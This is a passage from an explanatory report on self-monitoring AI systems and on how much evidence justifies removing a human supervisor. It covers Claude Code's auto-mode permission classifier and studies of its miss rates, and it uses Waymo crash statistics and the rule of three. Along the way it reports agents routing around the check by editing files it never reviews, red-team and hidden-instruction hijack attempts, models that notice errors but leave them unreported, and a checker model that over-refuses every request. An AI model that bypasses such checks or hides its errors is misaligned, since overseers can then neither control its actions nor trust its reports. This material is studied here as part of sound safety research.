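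Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied the design to neural networks that balanced a pendulum and drove a small rover. For the pendulum, they calculated the range of positions and speeds from which the simple controller could rebalance it. The rover was too complicated for such a calculation, so they gave it a safety envelope, a set of limits that can cover things like speed and distance from obstacles. They also warned that switching back and forth between controllers can make a machine unstable.

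Simplex avoids much of the problem of shared errors. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that copies of a learned component tend to share its design faults, which is a good reason to use a different, simpler kind of backup. The backup doesn't have to do the same job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) requires only that it can keep the system safe or make it safe. For the coding agent, the backup could be a short script that restores the previous billing program. The script can't write code, but engineers can test it thoroughly. The monitor could compare each night's invoices with the old program's and switch back if too many differ, but it has to do this before the invoices go out.

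The backup must also work when the complex system fails. Sha requires that faults in the complex system can't corrupt the simple backup, and that the backup can always run in time. A rollback script that the coding agent can edit would not meet this standard.

Simplex catches departures from a region that engineers have defined as safe. It won't catch a wrong answer inside that region, such as an overcharge too small to trigger the monitor. It also depends on what the monitor can detect. Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers can build simple emergency braking for a driverless car without AI, but it brakes abruptly and doesn't deal with every hazard. They suggest adding a more capable safety system between the main driving system and the emergency brake, as nuclear power stations do, where one system runs the plant, another keeps it within limits, and a third shuts it down. Nobody has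 to prove that the middle system always works, because its purpose is to make emergency shutdowns rare.

### The permission check in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode combines several of these mechanisms. Anthropic designed it mainly for two kinds of error: an agent doing more than the user wanted, and an agent misjudging how much an action will affect. Each action goes through up to four steps:

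1. Low-risk actions pass under fixed rules. These include reading files and editing files inside the project, where the user can review and reverse the changes.
2. Most other actions, such as running shell commands or using outside services, go to a separate classifier. A quick pass clears most of them, and the classifier considers the rest more carefully.
3. If the classifier blocks an action, it tells the agent why, and the agent looks for a safer route.
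4. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and control returns to the user. If there is no user to ask, the process ends.

The classifier is also a language model, so the design restricts its input to make it more independent. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, and must determine from these whether the user authorised what the agent is about to do. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to cancel a job, and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The check is meant to block this because the job might have belonged to someone else.

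When a block comes with a reason, the agent can usually find another way to do the task, so a false alarm leads to one more attempt instead of the loss of a whole night's work. The limit on blocks matters because an agent that is blocked repeatedly may have misunderstood its task, and a person can then correct it.

This check covers only permissions. The billing fix would pass at the first step because it is an ordinary edit to a project file, so other checks would have to find the overcharge. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also acknowledges that the classifier may allow a risky action when the user's intention is unclear, and recommends running the agent in an isolated environment.

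### What must follow detection

Bloomfield and Rushby describe four states a system can be in: working properly, in error, failed safely or failed unsafely. An error is an incorrect internal state that has not yet caused a failure. A check can detect an error but can't move the system out of that state, so they require the system to take remedial action whenever a runtime check fails.

The best response to an error is usually to correct it, so the system can return to normal work. The coding agent might rewrite its fix after a test fails. The new version has to pass every check again, since a hurried repair can introduce a new error, and there should be a limit on attempts. If the system can't correct the error, it should go to a safe state, as the Swedish signals did. It can also escalate to a person, but this works only if that person is available, has enough information to decide, and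 can act in time. The system needs a safe state to wait in until they respond. If there is nobody to ask, ending a Claude Code session is usually safe, but not if the agent is halfway through converting a database.

A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows what can happen when detection does not lead to an effective response. Bloomfield and Rushby recount how the sensors of an Uber self-driving car first registered a woman pushing a bicycle 5.6 seconds before the car hit her. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and because the classification kept changing, the software never determined her path. The changes were a sign that the car's perception was unreliable. A rule to slow down whenever an object ahead kept changing category might have given the car time to stop.

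A system that only detects errors is not self-monitoring, because it still needs a supervisor who is ready to act. If a billing monitor detects overcharges at three in the morning and only logs them, the wrong invoices will keep going out until somebody reads the log.

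## Testing whether the self-monitoring works

A coding agent may have automatic tests, a second model to review its work and a rollback script, and still let most of its errors through. Its owners can find out only by testing how many errors the whole system detects, reports and corrects. Research on language models suggests that a model can do one of these tasks well and the others badly. Test results also depend heavily on the choice of test cases. Published miss rates for the permission check in Claude Code's auto mode range from under 6 percent to 81 percent.

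### Whether language models correct their own mistakes

Early results were discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues argued that models couldn't fix their own reasoning without outside feedback, such as a test result, and that trying could make their answers worse. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites a later survey by Kamoi and colleagues, which found no successful self-correction from prompting alone except in tasks unusually well suited to it. The models in those studies are now several generations old. The studies also didn't establish whether the models lacked the knowledge to recognise their mistakes or had it and didn't use it.

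Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contained the error, such as a claim that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, Tsui inserted the identical words into the model's own reply and let the model continue from there. The "blind spot" is the share of its ability to recover that a model loses when the error is its own:

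blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the proportional drop in how often it reaches the right answer when an error is its own rather than the user's. A model that reaches the right answer in 80 of 100 cases when the error is the user's, but in only 28 when the error is its own, has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65 percent. Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5 percent across 14 open models, on problems ranging from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics.

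These models had the knowledge to correct the errors, since they corrected the same ones when the user made them. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89 percent. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, because typical examples in ordinary fine-tuning sets contain no words that signal a change of mind. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, learn from text that contains many such words, and they had little or no blind spot. After an error in its own output, the open model Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 4.5 percent of the time with its reasoning mode off and 89.4 percent with it on. The leading models now reason this way, so the 64.5 percent figure is a poor guide to their blind spots.

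The headline figure is also a poor guide to how well models catch the mistakes they make naturally. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as somebody else's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the rest. A company that has the same model review its work in a fresh session may therefore gain less than that figure suggests.

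*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), a smaller experiment with 30 cases per setting, also found that models flag an error more readily when it seems to come from someone else. Telling a model to distrust itself helped less than presenting the error as someone else's, but presenting it that way assumes that something has already located the suspicious step, which is often the hard part. According to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), Li found that weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones, whose remaining errors were deeper.

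Self-review can also introduce errors. In *SIRIS* (2026), thirteen models judged whether research recommendations still held despite faults in the simulator behind them, and then reviewed their choices. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and added 10 new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 but added 15, for a net gain of only two. Counting only corrections would have overstated the benefit of Terra's review.

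### Noticing, admitting and fixing an error

The agent whose fix overcharges customers has to notice that an invoice is wrong, admit the error to someone, and correct the code. A test that checks only the finished code can't show which of these steps failed.

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tests whether models notice a problem that nobody has pointed out. In each of its 223 professional tasks, the obvious reading of the request leads to a bad answer. In one, a manager wants a performance improvement plan for a difficult senior engineer. The files show that the engineer alone runs three critical systems and once sued an employer for wrongful termination, so the plan may well become evidence in court. Every leading model drafted a conventional plan with subjective goals that his lawyers could easily attack.

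A response passed only if it met all the core criteria for its task. The best of 16 models, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 27.9 percent of the time. The models looked competent because they could explain the relevant ideas when asked directly, and even failed responses met about half of the lesser criteria. The pass mark was strict, another language model did the grading, and newer models would probably score higher. But a system can't escalate a problem it hasn't detected, and a polished answer gives a reviewer little reason to look for one. The top eight models together solved 50.7 percent of the tasks, so a second model may detect some problems that the first one misses, even though models' errors are correlated.

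A model that can recognise an error may still not mention it. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) gave eight models false statements, both in isolation and inside a routine task. Inside the task, the models failed to correct between 19.3 and 89.6 percent of the statements. Even the models that were best at correcting isolated statements, at a rate of 99 percent, failed to correct 31 percent of those inside the task. A coding agent told to add a new discount might similarly implement a rule that it would have called a mistake if a programmer had asked about it. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) finds that models' disclosure of failure is unstable under reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.

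MetaLoop, a benchmark from the research recruitment company Prolific, compared 12 leading models with 460 people. Highly accurate models routinely approved their own errors, and only one model combined well-calibrated confidence with sensible bets on its answers. People also had trouble acting on their doubts, but were better than the models at noticing when a request needed clarification.

Models revise many more of their claims when explicitly prompted to reconsider. In *MEDLEY-BENCH*, Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues (2026) had 35 models analyse 130 cases, such as a diagnosis or a code review. The models then revised their analyses twice, first on their own and then after reading eight other models' answers. In a check on five of the models, a short list of questions about weak claims, counter-arguments and contradictions raised the share of claims they revised from 37 to 96 percent. But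 revising nearly every claim does not show that a model can find errors, and 100 of the 130 cases had no single right answer.

Abtahi and colleagues also conclude that larger models are better at evaluating reasoning but no better at control, which includes adjusting their approach and resisting unjustified pressure. Their scores only weakly support this. Across the four GPT models they compare, from GPT-4.1 Nano to GPT-5.4, evaluation rises from 46.3 to 67.5 and control from 62.1 to 82.3.

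Other agents' opinions can also mislead a model. In another test of 11 models, Abtahi and colleagues reversed the figures for how far the other models agreed but left their arguments unchanged. Three models' scores moved by 1.5 points or less, which suggests that they were weighing the arguments. The scores of Mistral Small 3.1 and Qwen3-8B moved by about 12 and 7 points, apparently because they followed the majority. A reviewing agent that does the same might approve an overcharge because other agents had accepted it, so a company that uses several agents should test them together as well as separately.

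Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so testers should make test sessions look as much like ordinary work as possible.

### Why one check has so many miss rates

Auto mode is a good example of how much a miss rate depends on the test, because several groups have measured it:

| Test | Harmful or unauthorised actions | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases inside Anthropic | 52 | 17% |
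| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Outside red-teaming, before and after improvements | Not stated | 12%, then 7% |
| Ambiguous requests, April 2026 | 142 | 81% |
| The same requests, November 2026 | 24 | 54% |

Anthropic took the 52 real cases from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards. In these cases, the agent was trying to help but did more than the user wanted. The 17 percent miss rate corresponds to about nine misses, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 9 to 30 percent (Wilson formula). The sample also leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder for an automatic check to detect too.

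For the 1,000 synthetic cases, the interval is 4.4 to 7.3 percent. The two intervals don't overlap, so the difference is probably not just chance. Sending a password to an unknown website is wrong in almost any session, whereas an overeager action is wrong only because the user did not agree to it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but let the action through on weak evidence of consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

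The miss rate also depends on how readily the check flags an action. Its quick first pass missed 6.6 percent of the overeager actions but would have stopped 8.5 percent of ordinary ones. Adding the slower second pass cut false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised the miss rate to 17 percent. The full check is better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, with a d′ of about 3.6 compared with 2.9 for the first pass, but it misses more harmful actions because its threshold for stopping an action is higher.

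Apollo Research, an AI safety company, red-teamed the check, meaning it deliberately tried to defeat it, by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic. After Anthropic improved the check, Apollo tested it again on attacks it had held back. The check now caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. The fall in the miss rate from 12 to 7 percent combines the shared and held-back attacks, so it may slightly overstate the improvement. If the check had originally missed 12 percent of the held-back attacks, it would now miss about 8 percent. Anthropic warns against treating 7 percent as the miss rate in real use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The check missed 11 percent of the planted commands in the study with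 human testers, but those were a different selection.

The 81 percent figure comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 128 requests to delete code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The requests varied in how specific they were, how many targets they might cover and how much damage a mistake could do. A fixed policy determined which targets the agent was allowed to touch. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 were unauthorised, and auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, or 81 percent (95 percent confidence interval 73.8 to 87.4 percent). Ji and colleagues attribute the difference between this result and Anthropic's 17 percent to the different cases tested, and don't regard either figure as wrong.

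Some of the actions never reached the check. Auto mode doesn't review edits to project files, but in this test some of those files recorded the state of running systems. When the usual command for removing stored files was unavailable, the agent edited the list of files instead. All 51 unauthorised edits of this kind went through. The check also missed 70 percent of the actions it did review.

The check stopped 19 percent of the unauthorised actions and 20 percent of the authorised ones, so in this test it could not tell them apart. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same requests on newer versions of Claude Code and on two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, and found a likely reason. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request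 nor any earlier output. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files without saying whose, when the answer key allows it to delete only the user's own.

It is debatable whether these misses are the check's fault. Nobody could have worked out the missing rule from the request. But Anthropic instructs the check to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. By that standard, the check should have stopped the agent from guessing whose files to delete.

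Claude Code judged the recorded actions much more accurately when Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the missing limits to each request. Its miss rate fell from 67 to 8 percent, and its false alarm rate from 42 to 2 percent. The three agents then repeated all the tasks with these sentences, and none attempted an unauthorised action in 384 runs. However, the sentences came from the answer key, and a real user may well forget a limit.

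Product version explains less of the variation than one might expect. Anthropic's 17 percent and Ji and colleagues' 81 percent both date from the period when auto mode ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In November, the newer check missed 13 of 24 unauthorised actions, or 54 percent. The confidence interval of 35 to 72 percent includes the earlier figure of 70 percent, so the newer check may be no better. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same 24 actions, it missed 10 in one run and 16 in another. The agent itself seems to have improved more, sending the check 24 unauthorised actions compared with 91 in April, although the two research groups may have counted somewhat differently.

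Yang and colleagues also show how a low miss rate can mislead. Replacing Claude Code's checking model with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 cut the misses from 10 to 1. But the new model refused to answer any request that reached the second pass, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134. Codex's check often detected a problem but still let the action through. In one run with the limits stated, it gave 76 of the 84 unauthorised actions a low authorisation rating. Of these, it blocked all 46 it considered high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it considered medium-risk, usually on the grounds that the action was small or reversible.

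### A test plan

Each kind of test case finds errors that others miss, so a company that wants its coding agent to merge billing fixes without approval should use several:

| Test cases | Example for the billing agent |
|---|---|
| Planted faults | A fix that applies two discounts in the wrong order, paired with a correct version |
| Real incidents | An overcharge that a customer reported last year |
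| Unfamiliar conditions | A missing exchange-rate file or a broken test command |
| Attacks by outside testers | A harmful change disguised as routine maintenance |
| Held-out cases | New faults and incidents that the developers have never seen |

Planted faults are the easiest to produce in large numbers. The testers know the right answer in advance, so they can also see what the system did with each fault it noticed. Suppose they plant 100 faults in billing fixes:

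| What the agent did | Faults |
|---|---|
| Noticed the fault and fixed it correctly | 50 |
| Noticed it and escalated it in time | 10 |
| Noticed it but neither fixed nor reported it | 10 |
| Did not notice it | 30 |

The agent noticed 70 faults, but 40 would still reach customers, so its miss rate is 40 percent. Separating the last two rows takes extra work, such as asking the agent about the faulty line afterwards in a new session. The distinction is useful because better instructions might get the agent to report the ten faults it noticed but didn't report, while the thirty it didn't notice probably need a different check. The testers should also count how many correct versions the agent spoils.

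The planted faults must be ones the check has a chance to stop. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs tried to hijack Claude models with instructions hidden in material they read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded with auto mode on. But even without auto mode, the average success rate was only 0.09 percent, so the evaluation barely measured what auto mode contributed. To measure a check on its own, testers can submit harmful actions to it directly, as long as nothing carries them out.

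Real incidents include mistakes that nobody would think to plant. A company should collect them from customer complaints and accounting corrections as well as from its own reviewers, who can report only what they noticed. There may be only a few dozen, in which case the confidence interval for the miss rate will be wide. The company should report real and synthetic cases separately, because adding a thousand synthetic cases and publishing a combined rate would hide that uncertainty. With Anthropic's two sets, for example, the combined rate would be about 6 percent, almost entirely because of the synthetic cases.

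To test the agent under unfamiliar conditions, testers can remove a command, withhold a file or leave an instruction vague, then see whether it stops, asks for help or finds a way around the check. They should compare the final state of the billing database with the correct one as well as read the check's log, because the log won't contain actions that bypassed the check. They should also run each case several times, since the check may judge the same action differently from one day to the next.

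Outside testers are less likely to share the developers' assumptions. Anthropic had documented that edits to project files skip its check, but Ji and colleagues measured what could happen when those files controlled something important. Outsiders should be free to attack the whole system, including its tests, permissions and rollback script, in an isolated copy where they can't harm real customers.

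Finally, someone other than the developers should hold back some test cases until the system is finished. The rules for judging those cases should also be fixed beforehand, because a disappointing result may tempt the company to reclassify a few misses as acceptable. Once developers have studied a held-out case and changed the system in response, success on that case no longer shows that the system can handle new ones, so the next round of testing needs fresh cases.

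## Deciding how much evidence is enough

A company that has tested its system well still has to decide whether the results justify removing the supervisor. That depends largely on the number of cases tested, because a system that rarely fails can easily get through a short test without failing.

### What a record without failures shows

Suppose a system fails in a share p of cases, and each case is independent of the others. Its chance of getting through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

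(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

According to the statistical rule of three, if a set of trials produces no errors, the upper bound on the error rate, at 95 percent confidence, is about three divided by the number of trials. If doctors review 250 automatic prescription renewals, as in a pilot in Utah, and find no errors, the upper bound is 3/250, or 1.2 percent. The true rate may be much lower, but the reviewers can't rule out 120 errors in the next 10,000 renewals.

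If a fleet drives 50,000 miles without a crash, a distance that appears in California's testing rules, the upper bound on its crash rate is 6 per 100,000 miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, gives a rate of about 0.19 reported crashes per 100,000 miles for American drivers in 2013, so the bound is about 30 times the human rate. An average driver has a 91 percent chance of covering 50,000 miles without a reported crash, and a driver ten times worse still has a 39 percent chance, so the test can reliably detect only drivers who are much worse than that.

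A few failures don't make a record useless, but they raise the bound:

| Failures | 95% upper bound | Bound for 250 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.2% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1.9% |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 2.5% |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 3.1% |

The company has to choose the number of cases in advance and report every run. A system that fails in 1 percent of cases has about an 8 percent chance of completing a 250-case test without a failure. If its developers may start again after each failed run, they have a 57 percent chance of a run without failures within ten attempts, even if they never improve the system.

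The formula also assumes that the cases are a random sample of the system's future work. If only 12 of the 250 patients had kidney disease, the upper bound for such patients alone is about 22 percent. Another assumption is that the reviewers recognise every error. If the doctors spot only 60 percent of them, 250 reviewed cases provide about as much evidence as 150, and the bound rises to 2 percent. The count also doesn't measure how serious an error might be, so the first one could be a harmless duplicate or a fatal overdose.

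### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to deaths on the road. If R is the chance of driving one mile without a failure and C is the required confidence, then

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

In 2013, there were 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. Driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

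These distances would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet as safe as human drivers would have to cover 8.8 billion miles for developers to estimate its fatality rate to within 20 percent. If the cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers, they would need about 11 billion miles for an 80 percent chance of demonstrating it. For a 5 percent improvement, they would need 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove safety by test driving alone before they put the cars on sale.

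The larger figures depend on an approximation that works poorly when deaths are few. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) makes this criticism of mileage estimates from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo, and proposes a method for fleets with between zero and ten fatal crashes. The problem matters mainly for fleets that are much safer than human drivers, since a fleet only 20 percent safer would have dozens of deaths over the billions of miles it needs. For cars that cut deaths by 80 percent, one of the RAND formulas gives only 78 million miles, which can't be enough because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. An exact calculation suggests that such cars would need about 580 million miles to have a roughly 87 percent chance of proving themselves safer than human drivers, a distance that a large commercial service could cover.

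### Waymo's record

By June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. It reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its published rates and reductions imply roughly these numbers:

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers |
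|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 180 | 1,020 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 |

Luck can't plausibly explain either difference. Deaths are harder to judge because human drivers cause so few of them per mile. At the 2013 national rate, there would be about three deaths in 271 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5 percent chance of no deaths and about a 21 percent chance of no more than one. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it groups them with serious injuries instead of reporting them separately.

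A car with so few serious crashes probably also has few fatal ones, since many of the same mistakes cause both. But a car could avoid ordinary collisions and still have some rare fault that kills people, and that fault would appear in the combined category only after several deaths.

### Choosing the human comparison

The 82 percent figure depends on whom Waymo compares its cars with, and several choices can change it a good deal.

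The first step in comparing robotaxis with human drivers is to count the same thing for both. In 2022, police in the United States recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with 1.9 instead of 3.3 would make its cars look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

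Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported. Waymo assumes that police records miss 32 percent of injury crashes and raises the human rate to compensate. Without this adjustment, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent, instead of 82 percent.

Location makes a larger difference. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 90 percent fewer than the 6.71 for human drivers. In Phoenix, they have 0.56, 71 percent fewer than the 1.95 for human drivers. The cars perform about equally well in both cities, but the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco. Waymo therefore uses local crash records and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It can't yet adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

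The average for human drivers also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. That average is the right benchmark for estimating how robotaxis affect injuries on today's roads. A city deciding whether to replace sober professional drivers would want a stricter benchmark, but nobody publishes the mileage needed to calculate it. One insurance study with Swiss Re partly tested Waymo against a stricter benchmark by comparing its cars with recent models, which have better safety equipment. Waymo had 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims than the recent models and 92 percent fewer than all cars.

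*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), offers some independent support. It describes an IIHS study of about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The study still relied on crash reports and mileage from Waymo. Other companies didn't publish their mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates.

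Being safer than the average driver may not be enough for the public. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought even a tenfold reduction in deaths was far too small because driverless cars would still kill about 320 people a year in Germany. Making the safety target ten times stricter also multiplies the mileage needed to demonstrate it by ten, so a target of one-tenth of the human fatality rate would take 2.75 billion miles without a death. However, RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) notes that allowing imperfect cars on the road may help them improve sooner and so save more lives overall, though a backlash after early crashes could stop the industry.

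### Why average success misleads for agents

A coding agent's success rate is harder to interpret than a car's crash rate per mile, because its tasks differ so much in length and kind. If an agent completes each step correctly with probability r, and one uncorrected error ruins the task, its chance of finishing k steps correctly is rᵏ:

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
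|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

An agent that gets 99 percent of its steps right looks excellent in a short demonstration but fails most 100-step tasks. If it detects and corrects 80 percent of its errors as it works, only 0.2 percent of its steps leave an error behind, and its success rate on 100-step tasks rises from 37 to 82 percent.

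METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how models' success rates fall as tasks get longer. It times skilled people on a set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes 50 percent of the time. The 80 percent horizon uses tasks that the model completes 80 percent of the time.

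The task length at which a model succeeds half the time can be much longer than the length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time. In February 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put these at 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, then the best model on its list. A company that saw only the longer horizon might give the agent a full day's work, even though it would fail one in five tasks of about an hour. Newer models are more capable, but their headline figures could mislead in the same way.

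If each hour of work carried the same risk of failure, this model's 80 percent horizon would be about 4 hours 40 minutes. The measured horizon is less than a quarter of that, so some fairly short tasks must be difficult for the model for reasons other than length.

These horizons also don't extend to the reliability that unsupervised work often needs. METR fits a smooth curve to its results, and extending the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 to 99 percent success would give a horizon of about nine seconds. That number shouldn't be taken literally, because it lies far outside what the tests can establish. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a set of only about 230 tasks from about 80 families, and suggests that METR's published 80 percent horizons should perhaps be 20 percent longer. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving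 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

The kind of task can affect an AI agent's success more than the task's length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimate from August to mid-October was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Length had a smaller effect. In October, the agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight.

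Averaging the success rates of 79 percent for monitoring and 25 percent for serving code gives a figure that describes neither kind of work and changes with the mix of tasks. If 90 percent of an agent's tasks were monitoring and the rest were serving code, it would succeed in about 74 percent of them. With the proportions reversed, the same agent would succeed in about 30 percent. OpenAI similarly warns that although success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23 percent in March, researchers may have changed the tasks they gave the agents.

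*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring a model's profile of strengths and weaknesses, because a model may match experts at one task and fail at another that most people find simple. A profile used to decide on supervision should be divided along the boundaries of the operating domain. The company with the billing agent needs separate results for discounts, currency conversions and refunds, and can stop supervising discounts while it continues to check the other two.

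A success rate also lumps together harmless and harmful failures. An agent that finishes half its tasks and hands back the rest untouched may be safe to leave alone, if not very useful, while one that finishes 95 percent and silently corrupts data in the other 5 percent is unsafe. The rule of three should therefore apply only to harmful failures that nothing catches.

### What design knowledge adds to testing

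For the most dangerous systems, no practical amount of testing is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if engineers test a system for n hours without a failure and know nothing else about it, the chance of another n hours without one is only about even. For example, if we treat every failure rate as equally likely before the test, the chance of m more hours without a failure is n/(n + m), which is one half when m equals n.

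Regulators require that a catastrophic failure in a commercial aircraft happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Testing for a billion hours would take one aircraft about 115,000 years and a thousand aircraft more than a century. Manufacturers still certify aircraft, and the safety record justifies it, because they also examine the design and construction for faults and must explain why each critical part will work as intended.

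Knowledge of a system's design makes a test stronger evidence. Suppose engineers are 95 percent confident that a system contains no relevant faults. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that after n hours without failure, the engineers can expect about 10n more. The calculation assumes the worst case for the remaining 5 percent, in which a faulty system fails just rarely enough to pass the test and then fails later. Even so, the chance of ten times as many hours without failure is at least 96 percent. Without design knowledge, the formula above would give about 9 percent.

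Almost all of this benefit comes from the initial 95 percent, so the argument is only as good as the engineers' reasons for believing it. They can have good reasons when the system is a conventional flight controller whose parts they understand. Bloomfield and Rushby think this kind of understanding is currently infeasible for systems that learn from examples, because nobody can inspect a large neural network and explain why it will behave correctly in cases it has never met. Even a million passed tests would not provide that explanation.

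They favour putting the design knowledge into simpler parts around the AI, as the Simplex design does. If engineers can show that the billing agent's fixed rules and rollback script limit the damage from any bad fix, they need much less evidence about the model itself.

For less demanding targets, such as one failure in a thousand cases, testing can provide most of the evidence. Testers still have to draw cases at random from realistic work, reproduce the real environment and judge each result correctly, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider very demanding even for these targets.

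Design knowledge also lets a system go into service before anyone has evidence for its whole lifetime. A new aircraft type might need only 100,000 safe hours in its first year, when few of them are flying. With strong design evidence, 10,000 hours of testing would support that first year, and the experience gained in it would then support the next. Koopman has criticised this approach, called bootstrapping, when it depends only on tests and accumulated experience. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that it needs good prior evidence, and acknowledge that early users accept a greater risk than later ones.

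### Records from supervised use

A good supervisor prevents failures that would otherwise appear in the system's record. Developers usually test driverless cars with a trained operator at the wheel, who takes over when a crash seems likely. If the operator prevents 90 percent of the crashes that the car would otherwise have had, 50,000 miles without a crash provide only as much evidence as 5,000 crash-free miles without an operator. The upper bound on the unsupervised crash rate rises from 6 to 60 per 100,000 miles.

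In general, if a supervisor prevents a share c of failures, a clean record of n cases gives

p ≈ 3 / (n × (1 − c))

As the supervisors' catch rate, c, approaches 100 percent, the record provides almost no evidence about the system itself. An organisation can't justify relying on such a record by assuming that its supervisors prevent few failures, unless it has measured their catch rate with planted errors.

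A safety record should count interventions as well as accidents. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers examine each takeover to work out what the car would have done and whether it would have crashed. This recovers much of the evidence lost when an operator prevents a crash, but it depends on the accuracy of the reconstruction. A nervous operator may take over dozens of times when the car is in no danger, and an inattentive one may miss an error that happens to do no harm. Reconstruction is easier for a coding agent that works on a billing system, because engineers can run each rejected change in an isolated copy of the system and see which customers it would have overcharged.

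Supervised and unsupervised results should also stay separate. IIHS's comparison used only the 64 of Waymo's 89 police-reportable crashes that happened in driverless operation. Even Waymo's driverless record includes some human help, because the cars can request information from remote staff in unusual situations. The record is good evidence of how safe the whole service is, but not of how safe the same cars would be without those staff.

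### Updates and new settings

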